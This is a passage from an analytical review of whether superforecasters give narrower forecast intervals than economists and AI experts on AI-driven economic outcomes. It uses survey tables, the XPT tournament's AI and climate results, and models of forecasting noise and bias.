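| Wealth share, 2030 | 3.45 | 4.06 | 3.27 | 1.41 | 1.81 | 1.57 |
| Wealth share, 2050 | 5.77 | 5.88 | 5.34 | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.41 |

Superforecasters' pooled forecasts for 2030 are narrower than those of economists and AI experts, mainly because individual superforecasters are surer of their own answers. This accounts for at least 70% of the gap in variance with either group on all five outcomes. On participation, superforecasters disagreed with one another exactly as much as economists did, so the whole gap between those two groups came from superforecasters' narrower individual distributions.

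The results for 2050 are more mixed. Superforecasters were just as unsure as economists about unemployment and slightly more unsure about income, but they agreed with one another more. The largest gap in the survey was between superforecasters and AI experts on participation in 2050. Individuals in the two groups were equally unsure, but the AI experts disagreed with one another more than twice as much about where participation was heading. On the wealth share, superforecasters were individually more confident than either group of experts but disagreed more among themselves.

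Uncertainty about which AI scenario will happen accounts for at most about 6% of the variance in these figures in each of the three groups, and often less than 3%. The rest comes from uncertainty and disagreement about the economy within each scenario, including how it would respond to AI. A narrow range therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the forecaster is confident about how fast AI will advance.

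### Typical ranges

Pooled standard deviations are sensitive to unusual forecasters. The median 10th and 90th percentiles are less sensitive, and they give superforecasters much less of a lead. They are also available from a second survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. LEAP puts new questions to computer scientists, economists, AI industry staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public about once a month. In February 2026 it included a shortened version of the economic survey, which 54 economists, 126 AI experts from industry and policy, 51 computer scientists and 54 superforecasters answered. Karger and colleagues report both sets of results. All figures are percentages:

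| Outcome | Economists, main survey | AI experts, main survey | Superforecasters, main survey | Economists, LEAP | AI experts, LEAP | Superforecasters, LEAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, 2030 | 1.0–4.0 | 1.2–4.4 | 1.0–4.0 | 0.6–5.0 | 0.5–5.1 | 1.0–4.4 |
| Growth, 2050 | 0.4–5.0 | 1.2–5.3 | 1.0–5.0 | 0.9–5.7 | 0.9–6.1 | 0.8–5.0 |
| Participation, 2030 | 57.3–65.0 | 57.9–65.0 | 59.0–65.0 | 57.7–64.7 | 57.7–65.0 | 58.0–65.2 |
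| Participation, 2050 | 50.0–65.0 | 53.7–65.0 | 52.0–64.0 | 55.4–64.3 | 53.8–64.3 | 55.0–66.0 |
| Wealth share, 2030 | 69.0–78.0 | 68.0–77.0 | 69.0–75.0 | 68.0–77.2 | 68.5–77.4 | 68.0–76.0 |
| Wealth share, 2050 | 69.0–80.2 | 67.9–82.1 | 65.0–80.0 | 68.0–80.2 | 69.0–82.0 | 66.0–79.6 |
| Unemployment, 2030 | 3.0–7.8 | 3.1–8.3 | 3.5–8.7 | not asked | not asked | not asked |
| Unemployment, 2050 | 2.8–9.8 | 3.0–10.0 | 2.5–9.6 | not asked | not asked | not asked |

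In the main survey, superforecasters' range was narrower than the economists' on four of these eight outcomes, the same on one and wider on three. In LEAP, it was narrower on three of six and wider on the other three. In both surveys, superforecasters gave narrower ranges for growth in 2050 and the wealth share in 2030, and a wider one for the wealth share in 2050. For participation in 2050, their range was three points narrower than the economists' in the main survey but about two points wider in LEAP.

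Each of these ranges runs from the median 10th percentile to the median 90th percentile, which may come from different people, so its width may not match any one person's interval. Murphy and colleagues warn against reading such a range as a typical confidence interval. It would be better to calculate the width of each person's interval and compare the groups' median widths, but neither paper gives those medians for superforecasters and experts.

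For growth in 2030, economists and superforecasters in the main survey both had a median range of 1% to 4%, but the economists' pooled standard deviation was larger, at 1.49 points against 1.25. A few people with very wide ranges can raise a pooled variance, which depends on averages, without moving the median. Here the economists' wide ranges extended mostly downwards. A quarter of economists put their 10th percentile at 0% or lower, while three-quarters of superforecasters put theirs at 0.7% or higher. The groups' 90th percentiles were almost identical, with the middle half of each group between 3.5% and 5%.

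The pooled forecasts show this too, with economists giving a 4.9% chance that the economy would shrink on average over the five years, about twice the superforecasters' 2.4%. Economists' wider spread on near-term growth in this survey therefore came largely from giving more weight to stagnation rather than to an AI boom. LEAP's economists did allow for higher growth than its superforecasters, with a median 90th percentile of 5.0% against 4.4%.

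### Forecasts that assume rapid AI progress

Everyone's ranges widened when they assumed the rapid scenario, and the superforecasters' widened enough to make the pattern less clear. Their pooled spread was still smaller than the economists' on seven of the ten outcomes and smaller than the AI experts' on nine, but it was the smallest of the three on only six. The economists had a smaller spread than the superforecasters on participation and unemployment in 2030 and on the wealth share in 2050.

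Judging by their typical ranges, superforecasters were if anything less confident than economists. Assuming rapid progress, their range was wider on five of the eight outcomes in the main survey and equal on one. In LEAP, it was wider on four of six. For the wealth share in 2050, superforecasters in the main survey gave a range of 65% to 85%, and economists gave 69.9% to 85.2%.

Superforecasters also gave a higher probability than economists to economic growth above 10% a year. For 2030, their pooled forecasts in the rapid scenario put the chance at 3.4%, compared with 1.5% for economists and 3.5% for AI experts. For 2050, the figures were 5.6%, 5.0% and 10.4%. These results give little support to the idea that superforecasters rule out extreme outcomes more readily than economists do.

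The pooled figures for growth probably understate the upper tail, because Karger and colleagues capped growth at 10% to stop extreme forecasts from dominating the variance. AI experts had the smallest pooled spread on growth in 2050 under rapid progress, at 2.48 points, although their typical range was the widest, at 2.3% to 9.3%. The cap is the most likely explanation, since AI experts put far more probability above 10% than anyone else.

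The forecasts of labour force participation in 2050 are more puzzling. Under rapid progress, the superforecasters' pooled standard deviation was 6.3 points, against 8.2 for economists and 7.7 for AI experts. Yet a quarter of the superforecasters put their central forecast at 35.9% or lower and a quarter put it at 60% or higher. That much disagreement requires a standard deviation of about 9 points, even if each forecaster were certain of their own forecast. A quarter of the superforecasters also put their 10th percentile at 15% or lower, while the corresponding figure for economists was 40%.

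The pooled figure must therefore exclude some of these people or give them less weight. The researchers may have dropped their answers as incoherent, excluded them in other checks or capped them. They also gave less weight in the rapid scenario to people who thought it unlikely. The 6.3 figure is therefore a poor measure of how far apart the superforecasters were.

### Could the difference be chance?

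Karger and colleagues give no margins of error for the standard deviations and no accompanying test of whether the groups differ. They give 95% confidence intervals for the median percentiles, and these overlap heavily between groups. For growth in 2030, the interval around the median 90th percentile runs from 3.5% to 4.5% for superforecasters and from 4.0% to 5.0% for economists.

The pooled figures also seem to be based on fewer people than the headline sample. According to the table of dropped cases, the researchers removed 17.4% of superforecasters' growth distributions for 2030 and 8.7% for 2050. These percentages match four and two people out of 23, but no whole number of the 35 superforecasters in the growth charts. Similar arithmetic for the other outcomes suggests that about twenty superforecasters and forty economists remained in a typical comparison.

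Groups of that size are too small for a precise comparison of their spreads. If the standard deviation of people's contributions to their group's variance is as large as the average contribution, then by a rough calculation, the ratio of the spreads of 20 superforecasters and 40 economists would have a standard error of about 14%. Only the gaps on participation in 2050 (27%) and income in 2030 (24%) come close to twice that. The 16% gap on growth in 2030 could easily be due to chance.

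Superforecasters had a smaller spread than economists on all ten outcomes, but these are probably not ten independent results. The same few people answered all ten questions, and someone who gives narrow ranges for growth probably gives narrow ranges for unemployment too. A handful of unusually confident superforecasters could produce most of the pattern. If the outcomes were independent and the groups really the same, the pattern would occur only about once in a thousand tries, but correlated answers would make it more likely than that.

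LEAP offers a partial check because it has more superforecasters and a different set of experts. Its results support a difference on growth, where superforecasters had narrower ranges than economists, AI experts and computer scientists for both years, but give little support for a difference on participation. Based on both surveys, superforecasters' unconditional forecasts are probably roughly a tenth less spread out than experts', with a good chance that the true difference on any given outcome is close to zero.

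### Questions about AI itself

The economic outcomes above are only indirectly about AI. There are few comparisons of superforecasters' and experts' ranges on questions about what AI systems will be able to do.

One comparison comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Participants forecast how much less computation it would take in 2024 and 2030 to train a system to classify images as well as AlexNet, an influential neural network from 2012. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* converts the median 5th and 95th percentiles into yearly rates of improvement. The superforecasters' range was 0.09 to 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, or efficiency gains of about 23% to 58%. The experts' range was 0.15 to 0.23, or about 41% to 70%.

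The superforecasters' range was wider than the experts' and extended lower. Both ranges were far below the estimate of the research group Epoch AI, whose 80% interval for progress in language and vision algorithms was 0.35 to 0.75. Superforecasters therefore aren't always more confident than experts about AI, but one question can't establish a general pattern, especially as these ranges again combine different people's percentiles.

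In April and May 2026, LEAP asked people how much AI will change society. They divided their probability among the levels of the Technological Richter Scale, which ranks technologies by impact. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the average answers for 2040. Experts put 35% on level 8, which includes electricity, 24% on level 9, which includes agriculture, and 11% on level 10, which includes the rise of humans. Superforecasters put 34%, 23% and 8.5% on the same levels. Their pooled distribution was almost as spread out as the experts', at least in the upper part of the scale.

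LEAP has also asked many questions about capabilities, such as how well AI will score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems. For most of its numerical questions, it collects 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, which give a 50% interval instead of an 80% one. These data should allow a good comparison of interval widths. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), on AI in science and medicine, had answers from 58 superforecasters and 277 experts. However, Murphy and colleagues' main comparisons of the two groups use only median forecasts, and they leave the widths of individuals' ranges to later work. The institute's 2026 summary likewise gives a 25th and 75th percentile for when experts expect human-level AI but only a median year for superforecasters.

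A comparison of pooled spreads could turn out differently on these questions, because experts disagree much more about AI than about the economy. Across LEAP's first three waves, disagreement made up 51% of the variance in experts' forecasts. In the economic survey, it made up 7% to 17% of the variance in economists' and AI experts' forecasts for 2030. When asked what share of US working hours generative AI would assist in 2030, a quarter of LEAP's experts gave a central forecast of 9% or less and a quarter gave 30% or more. If superforecasters agreed with one another more than experts do, their pooled forecast would be narrower even if each of them was as unsure as the average expert.

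Some evidence suggests that superforecasters agree with one another more than experts do, but it is inconsistent. In the main economic survey, the middle half of superforecasters gave the rapid scenario a probability of 5% to 15%, compared with 7% to 20% for economists and 5% to 20% for AI experts. In LEAP a few months later, the superforecasters' middle half ranged from 10% to 28%, which was about as wide as the AI experts' range of 12% to 30% and wider than the computer scientists' 10% to 25%.

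## Why might their intervals be narrower?

No experiment has tested why superforecasters' pooled forecasts are narrower than experts', but several explanations can be checked against the survey data. The explanation that superforecasters rely more on base rates has some direct support, because they gave this as a reason for their forecasts. The lower probability they assign to rapid AI progress explains very little of the difference. Superforecasters also made less random error in the tournament, but the effect of this on their intervals is only inferred. The other explanations are mostly conjecture.

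A good explanation also has to account for why the gap appears much more in pooled spreads than in typical ranges, and why it is larger for the near future. The median gap with economists was 13% for 2030 and 3% for 2050.

### Reliance on base rates

The tournament's training taught people to start from how often similar events had happened. Karger and colleagues asked participants to explain their forecasts and used a language model to count the reasons they gave. Superforecasters were the only group whose leading reason was the historical trend, for both economic growth and growth in total factor productivity (output that extra labour and capital can't account for). Economists also often mentioned past growth.

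A forecaster could base an interval purely on history by using the US national accounts. Across the nine five-year periods from 1980–84 to 2020–24, growth averaged roughly 2.6% a year, with a standard deviation of about 0.9 points. The five-year figures ranged from about 1.2% in 2005–09 to about 4.0% in 1995–99. A bell curve with that average and spread has an 80% interval of 1.4% to 3.8%.

Now suppose that AI might break the trend, and that growth after a break would average 6%, with a standard deviation of 2 points. These figures are invented, but they show how the interval responds:

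| Chance of a break | 80% interval for growth | Chance of growth above 6% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4% to 3.8% | under 0.01% |
| 10% | 1.5% to 4.4% | 5% |
| 25% | 1.6% to 6.5% | 12.5% |

A 10% chance of a break raises the top of the 80% interval by only 0.6 points, even though it raises the chance of growth above 6% from almost zero to one in twenty. The interval leaves out the top tenth of the distribution, where most of the outcomes from an unlikely boom would fall. Two forecasters can therefore give similar intervals while disagreeing strongly about whether a break is possible.

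The typical superforecaster and the typical economist gave the same range for growth in 2030, 1% to 4%, which is slightly wider than history alone would suggest. The pooled forecasts differ more. Superforecasters gave a 2.4% chance that the economy shrinks on average over five years, and economists gave 4.9%. A bell curve based on historical growth puts the chance at about 0.2%, so superforecasters were closer to the base rate but still far above it.

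The other outcomes fit this explanation less well. If superforecasters rely more on past variation, their forecasts should be especially narrow for quantities that have been stable. The wealth share of the richest 10% of households has stayed between 62.7% and 73.2% since the mid-1980s, yet superforecasters' spread for 2030 was only 3% narrower than economists'. Their spread was 10% narrower for unemployment, which rises and falls with recessions.

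Karger and colleagues suggest that participants relied too heavily on the historical data, perhaps because the survey displayed it prominently beside the questions. All groups saw the same data, so this could explain a difference between them only if superforecasters gave the data more weight.

There is a reasonable case for relying on history, because the record already includes important new technologies. The IT boom of the late 1990s arguably added 0.65 percentage points a year to productivity growth, yet overall growth in those years was only just above the historical interval. Many economists in the survey similarly pointed out that electrification, cars and personal computers took decades to affect productivity.

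The argument against relying on the historical record is that it contains no example of machines able to do most human work, so it can't show how often such machines would cause a break in trend or how large the break would be. Even ordinary changes in trend can make a base rate misleading. US growth averaged 4.06% from 1951 to 1973, and a forecaster who relied on that figure would have been far too optimistic about the early 1980s, when growth was about 2.4%. An interval based on historical data has the right width only if the future resembles the period the data came from, which is the point in dispute with AI.

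### Less random error

Forecasts can also differ because of random error in people's judgement. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov, Tetlock and Mellers, 2021) presents a model that separates this error from other causes of inaccuracy.

They explain the model's three components, information, noise and bias, with a game in which someone tosses a fair coin twice and asks for the probability of two heads. The right answer is 25% for a forecaster who has seen neither toss. A forecaster who sees the first toss should say 50% after heads and 0% after tails. Her answers vary with the outcome, and this variation is called information. Another forecaster sees an unrelated toss and mistakes it for the first one. He also says 50% or 0%, but his answers have nothing to do with the outcome, so their variation is noise. A third forecaster wrongly thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time and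 says 36%, which is bias.

For real events, the model imagines a hidden variable, Z\*, that adds up all the evidence for and against an event. The event happens if Z\* is above zero. The forecaster sees an imperfect version, Z, and the components are:

- bias = average of Z − average of Z\*
- information = covariance of Z and Z\*
- noise = variance of Z − covariance of Z and Z\*

Z\* has a variance of 1, so information runs from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The model assumes that forecasters don't notice their own bias and noise. They report the probability Φ(Z / √(1 − information)), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

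A single forecast isn't enough to tell how much of its error is noise, so the researchers compared superforecasters with other participants on 140 yes/no questions from the tournament, using the forecasts that stood 30 days before each question resolved. Superforecasters had a lower noise estimate than trained teams (0.28 versus 0.65) and a higher information estimate (0.60 versus 0.44).

The table shows how much each component contributed to the superforecasters' lead, as a percentage of the Brier score the model expects for the comparison group:

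| Source of the lead | Over trained teams | Over untrained individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Less noise | 16.9% | 23.5% |
| Less bias | 10.0% | 15.0% |
| More information | 6.4% | 8.1% |
| Total | 33.3% | 46.6% |

Lower noise accounts for about half of the lead in both comparisons. The effect of changing one component depends on the levels of the other two, so Satopää and colleagues averaged each one's contribution over all six possible orders of changing them. Under the model, superforecasters almost certainly had less noise and more information than trained teams, but the probability that they had less bias is only 73%. The researchers also warn that the noise term may absorb systematic effects that the model leaves out.

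This is good evidence that superforecasters make less random error than other volunteers on short yes/no questions. The study did not cover intervals or compare superforecasters with domain experts, so applying it to the AI surveys requires further assumptions.

One way noise could matter is by shifting the middle of the interval. Suppose growth varies around the best possible forecast with a standard deviation of 1 point, and a forecaster's central estimate misses that forecast by a random error, also with a standard deviation of 1 point. The total error then has a standard deviation of about 1.41 points. If the forecaster ignores the random error when setting an 80% interval, the interval will contain the outcome only about 64% of the time. With half as much random error, the same interval would contain the outcome about 75% of the time.

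If forecasters knew how noisy they were, they would widen their intervals to compensate, and the less noisy forecaster's interval would be about 21% narrower. Lower noise could therefore justify the superforecasters' narrower intervals. But if forecasters don't notice their noise, as in the model, less noisy forecasters will give intervals of the same width, and those intervals will contain the outcome more often.

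Noise could also affect the stated widths, because a few unusually wide ranges can raise a pooled spread. If half a group gives a standard deviation of 0.8 and half gives 1.6, the average is 1.2, but the group's personal uncertainty comes out at 1.26. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, by Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, reports a related finding that simple averaging of probabilities improves accuracy almost entirely by reducing noise.

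The growth forecasts for 2030 fit this explanation, because some economists' very wide ranges raised their group's spread without moving its median. Those economists may have made random errors or had good reasons to be less certain. Asking them the same question again some weeks later would help distinguish between these possibilities.

Another result counts against the noise explanation. Noisier forecasters should contradict themselves more often, but the researchers had to drop about 10% of each group's distributions because they contradicted the same person's other answers. By that rough measure, superforecasters were no more consistent than economists.

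### Habits from short questions

Superforecasters earned their title on questions where the status quo usually held. Satopää and colleagues analysed only questions that stayed open for at most 180 days, and recoded them so that "yes" always meant change. The estimated base rate of change was about 19%. Untrained individuals overestimated the probability of change, while superforecasters slightly underestimated it, though their bias was within the margin of error of zero. A good forecaster could learn from years of such questions to be sceptical when people predict dramatic change.

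The competition may also have rewarded excessive confidence. In the last ten days before a question resolved, superforecasters became more biased than ordinary trained teams because their probabilities of change were too low. Satopää and colleagues suspect, but can't be sure, that some were trying to win. On the 0–1 scale, someone who believes an event has a 5% chance but says 0.5% improves their score from 0.0025 to 0.000025 if it doesn't happen. Their expected score gets slightly worse, rising from 0.0475 to 0.0495. But over ten such independent events, there is a 60% chance that none happens and the exaggerator beats an honest rival.

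The AI survey did not create the same incentive, because it paid superforecasters $60 an hour and offered prizes for the best written explanations, not for accuracy. Any effect on their intervals would have to come from a habit they kept after the tournament.

The gap in width between superforecasters' and economists' intervals was smaller for 2050 than for 2030 on four of the five outcomes. Superforecasters' personal uncertainty about growth rose by 60% between the two dates, compared with 42% for economists. If superforecasters' intervals were narrower because of a habit of expecting little change, the gap should have grown, because more can change over a longer period. The habit may affect only forecasts for the next few years, but this is conjecture.

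### Shared methods and discussion

Superforecasters may also agree because they learned the same methods. Many worked in the same elite teams, where they could see and debate each other's forecasts. Satopää and colleagues suggest that this helped them converge on more reliable judgements, but warn that reducing noise can make forecasters too uniform. If people agree because they share a method, they will also share its mistakes, and their pooled forecast will be too narrow.

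How the survey recruited people may have added to the superforecasters' similarity. Karger and colleagues found superforecasters through connections from earlier projects, but recruited economists from publication databases, conferences and university departments, so the economists probably had less experience in common.

Shared methods should mainly reduce disagreement among superforecasters, but most of the gap in width for 2030 comes from each superforecaster being more certain. Shared training could have caused that certainty, for example by teaching everyone to base the width of their intervals on historical data, but then the explanation would be their use of base rates.

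The results for 2050 fit the shared-methods explanation better, because superforecasters disagreed less than economists on every outcome except the wealth share. Shared methods can't easily explain that exception. The survey has no comparison between superforecasters who had worked together and those who had not, so it doesn't test the explanation directly.

### A lower chance of rapid AI progress

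Someone who considers rapid AI progress unlikely has less reason to allow for unusual growth, which may make their intervals narrower. This effect is small unless rapid progress would change growth enormously.

Suppose a forecaster expects growth of 2.4% without rapid progress, with a standard deviation of 1.2, and 4.0% with it, with a standard deviation of 1.8. If the chance of rapid progress is 10%, the formula that the researchers used to combine scenarios gives this overall variance:

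(0.9 × 1.2²) + (0.1 × 1.8²) + (0.9 × 0.1 × 1.6²) = 1.85

The overall standard deviation is about 1.36. Raising the chance of rapid progress to 25% increases it only to about 1.54, because most of the uncertainty is within each scenario.

The groups' actual probabilities were much closer together than 10% and 25%. In the main survey, superforecasters gave the rapid scenario an average of 12.6% and economists gave it 14.0%. With these probabilities, the example produces standard deviations of 1.40 and 1.41, while the groups' actual pooled standard deviations were 1.25 and 1.49. In LEAP, the median probabilities were further apart, at 15% for superforecasters and 20% for economists, but that difference would change the spread by only about 4%.

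Karger and colleagues also estimated each group's spread with the rapid scenario excluded. For growth in 2030, the spread was 1.16 points for superforecasters and 1.36 for economists. That is 15% smaller for superforecasters, compared with 16% when the scenario was included. Superforecasters still had the smaller spread on nine of the ten outcomes, all but the wealth share in 2030. If their doubts about rapid progress had caused the difference, excluding that scenario should have mostly removed it.

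This result depends on participants expecting fairly modest economic effects even from rapid progress. If the forecaster in the example expected 20% growth in the rapid scenario, the overall standard deviation would be 5.4 points with a 10% chance of rapid progress and 7.7 with a 25% chance. Some researchers have discussed growth of around 30% a year, but the median forecast of every group in the survey was far lower. The probability of rapid progress also matters much more for questions about AI itself, such as when a system will reach a certain level of ability.

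### Explanations on the experts' side

The gap may come more from the experts than from the superforecasters, because experts may know of more ways an extreme outcome could happen. In their written explanations, some economists discussed mass exit from the workforce, social unrest and loss of control over AI. One thought that an AI catastrophe could reduce economic growth to zero. AI policy researchers mentioned the risk of an investment bubble more often than any other group.

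If such knowledge widens experts' forecasts, the gap should be largest when everyone assumes rapid progress. For growth in 2030, the gap between superforecasters and economists did rise under that assumption, from 16% to 20%. But on three of the ten outcomes, the economists' spread became narrower than the superforecasters'. Superforecasters also gave growth above 10% a higher probability than economists did, so economists don't seem to have been more aware of a possible boom. Even where experts allow for more extreme outcomes, they may be right to, or they may be overestimating the likelihood of whatever they have studied most.

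Experts may also have had less practice than superforecasters in stating percentiles, which could make their ranges erratic. AI experts showed some sign of this, since their distributions contradicted their other answers nearly twice as often as superforecasters' did, but economists showed none. Superforecasters may not have had much practice with percentiles either, since the tournament's questions were mostly yes/no.

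The experts who agreed to take part may not be typical either, since very few of those invited finished the survey. The economists who took part were younger and less experienced than those invited, and only two came from the list of well-known economists. Weighting the answers by experience and region hardly changed the main results, but it can't correct for differences in opinion. People willing to spend eight hours on a survey about AI may have stronger or more unusual views about it than their colleagues, which would increase disagreement, though they may instead have taken part for the pay of $100 an hour.

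LEAP's separate sample of experts also gave wider ranges for growth than its superforecasters did, which makes it less likely that one unusual sample produced the result. Selection could still explain the result, because experts who volunteer for long forecasting surveys may differ from those who refuse.

### Most people's intervals are too narrow

People asked for a range usually give one that is too narrow, so the experts' wider forecasts may be better. Satopää and colleagues note that forecasters are often overconfident, and that random error alone can cause this by pushing well-calibrated probabilities too far from the base rate. This tendency also makes lack of practice an odd explanation for the experts' wider ranges, since we would normally expect inexperienced people to give narrow ones.

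A survey of forecasts about AI shows how severe the problem can be. In November 2024, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini invited readers of his website to make 30 forecasts for 2027 and 2030 (*You should forecast the future of AI*). Many of these were 90% intervals. One was for the percentage of human participants that the best AI system would beat in a well-known programming contest, where an interval of 0 to 100 was certain to be right.

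Carlini (2025) reported in February that the respondents' ranges were so narrow and so far apart that at least half of them were bound to miss, whatever the result. A calibrated group could still do badly on one surprising question, but Carlini saw overconfidence throughout the survey, although the ranges for a few questions looked reasonable. Some respondents were 90% sure that the most valuable AI companies would be worth between $300 billion and $500 billion.

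Carlini had not yet scored any answers, and did not say how many people responded or identify any superforecasters among them. The survey is therefore evidence of how a self-selected group of people interested in AI state their uncertainty, but it can't show whether superforecasters do better.

One pattern in the answers suggests a link between scepticism and narrow ranges. People who thought training an AI model could cost tens of billions of dollars gave much wider ranges than those who were sure it would never cost more than one billion. This is partly arithmetic, because a range that reaches tens of billions has more room to be wide. But the sceptics' ranges were also the ones that would be wrong if spending kept rising.

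## How have their forecasts about AI turned out?

Superforecasters have mostly underestimated how fast AI systems would improve on tests of ability, and by more than experts did. The main evidence is a few related questions from the 2022 XPT. But in a trial of how much AI helps beginners in a laboratory, AI was less useful than almost everyone expected, and superforecasters' predictions were the closest.

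### The 2022 tournament

The XPT ran from June to October 2022 and put 172 questions on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics to its 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. For numerical questions on AI progress, participants gave their 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles, with the 5th and 95th giving a 90% interval. They worked in teams, exchanged written arguments and could revise their forecasts until 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

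According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the organisers wanted to compare people's accuracy on questions ending in 2024, 2030 and 2050. They also paid bonuses for persuasive arguments and for correctly predicting other participants' forecasts, to test whether these skills were early signs of a reliable long-range forecaster.

Conditions in the XPT were harder than in the original tournament, where superforecasters earned their title. In that tournament they could update a forecast until the question closed, but their XPT answers had to stand for two years or more. One participant recalled in the comments on the announcement that a first forecast on a pandemic question took about 90 minutes and that teammates often took over a week to respond.

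The experts were also an unusual group. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of superforecasters. About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. The line between the groups was not always sharp. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, as saying he felt no less informed about AI risk than the experts he dealt with.

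### Four results that came early

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. The institute published its analysis that September and summarised it in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Four of the outcomes were AI results, to which the two groups had given these probabilities:

| Result | What the test involves | Superforecasters | Experts |
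|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | Problems from school mathematics competitions | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including law and medicine | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | Questions about passages several thousand words long | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | The leading world contest for school students | 2.3% | 8.6% |

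For the first three tests, these figures appear to be the probabilities that AI systems would score at least as high as they did. If so, both groups expected slower progress than occurred on all four questions, and the superforecasters' probability was always less than half the experts'. On average, superforecasters gave the actual results a probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%.

A 2.3% event should happen about once in 43 tries, so the Olympiad result alone doesn't prove that the superforecasters were wrong. But three other results they had considered unlikely also happened.

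### Did the outcomes fall inside their intervals?

The same probabilities allow a rough calculation of coverage. If a group gave a 9.3% chance to a MATH score at least as high as the actual one, the result was at about the 91st percentile of the group's distribution. That is just outside an 80% interval but inside a 90% interval, which ends at the 95th percentile. Applying this to all four results gives:

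| Group | Inside the 80% interval | Inside the 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Experts | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Average for a calibrated forecaster | 3.2 of 4 | 3.6 of 4 |

These counts are calculated from the institute's published probabilities, not taken from its own analysis of coverage. They describe each group's combined forecast, so individual forecasters' intervals may have done better or worse.

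The superforecasters' 80% intervals missed three of the four results, but two of the misses were narrow. The MATH and MMLU results fell at about the 91st and 93rd percentiles of the superforecasters' forecasts, so combining the forecasts slightly differently might have put both inside the intervals. The experts' intervals contained about as many results as they should have, even though all four results were above the experts' medians.

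We can't tell from these probabilities whether the experts did better because they gave wider ranges or because they expected faster progress. A range that is too narrow needs a different correction from one centred in the wrong place. The forecasts missed all four results in the same direction, so at least part of the error came from where the ranges were centred.

### The cost of computing

Two more XPT questions were about the resources that go into AI. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compared the answers of 31 or 32 superforecasters with estimates from Epoch AI.

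In one question, superforecasters predicted how much computing a dollar would buy by the end of 2024. Converted into arithmetic operations per dollar, their median was 7 × 10¹⁷, with a 90% range of 3.6 × 10¹⁷ to 1.5 × 10¹⁸. By 2023, Epoch's estimate was already 4.2 × 10¹⁸, six times the median and almost three times the top of the range. Different definitions may explain some of the gap, since the question was about a "widely-used processor" and Epoch's estimate was for the best available chips.

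The other question was how much the computing for the largest AI experiment would cost by the end of 2024. The superforecasters' median was $35 million, with a 90% range of $10 million to $70 million. In a personal follow-up, *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model*, Hadshar cites Epoch's estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4 cost about $50 million to train in 2022. The actual cost had therefore passed the superforecasters' median for 2024 around the time they gave it.

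The actual cost in 2024 probably fell outside the superforecasters' 90% range too. Hadshar reports that Epoch estimated the cost of the largest training run at $60 million in 2023 and expected spending to grow by 34% to 91% a year. At those rates, the cost in 2024 would have been between $80 million and $115 million. If it did fall outside the range, the superforecasters' 90% ranges contained three of the six outcomes considered so far. The experts' median forecast for 2024 was $60 million, but this combines experts of every kind, because only five or six AI specialists answered the computing questions.

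Commenters on Hadshar's follow-up argued about how bad these forecasts were. One was "honestly baffled" that the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the most expensive run in 2030 was only $250 million, when Microsoft had invested a billion dollars in OpenAI in 2019, about half of it in computing. Another replied that the forecasts were low but not ridiculous, since they predated ChatGPT and any serious information about GPT-4. At the growth rates Epoch estimated, spending would pass $250 million between 2025 and 2028.

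Superforecasters had a reason to distrust steep trends. One XPT team noted that a trend OpenAI published in 2018 implied that the largest experiment of 2021 would cost between $0.2 billion and $1.5 billion, while GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who built a well-known model of AI timelines, had forecast a $1 billion training run by 2025, but by 2022 she considered it less likely. Hadshar, who worked with the institute that ran the tournament, expected Cotra's forecast to be wrong too, but by much less than the superforecasters'.

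### The other questions

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles of a bell curve. The difference was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

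Individual participants did not beat two simple methods, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple methods do well on both. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median forecasts beat the no-change method, but they did not beat the trend method.

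Superforecasters gave lower probabilities than experts to all four AI results, yet tied with them overall, so they must have done better on some other questions. Two of these were about climate technology, where progress was slower than either group expected:

| Quantity in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
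| CO₂ captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

Superforecasters were closer than experts on both, but still far off. They expected 32 times as much carbon capture as there was, while experts expected 60 times as much.

### Does one cautious habit explain both?

Superforecasters expected less technological progress than experts on all six results for which the institute's summary gives figures for both groups. This made them less accurate than experts on AI, where progress was fast, but more accurate on climate technology, where it was slow. A habit of expecting less change than experts do would explain this pattern. However, the six results are not a random sample, because the institute selected surprising ones.

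XPT teams' written arguments partly fit this explanation. One team noted that the efficiency of training image classifiers had improved 44-fold, and that such growth is hard to sustain and usually reverts to the mean. Others argued that training costs had been stuck at around $10 million for several years, that technology companies were cutting back, or that the recent spending had been researchers "showing off". Forecasters who predicted higher spending started instead from company budgets or the cost of past megaprojects and assumed that spending would climb towards those levels.

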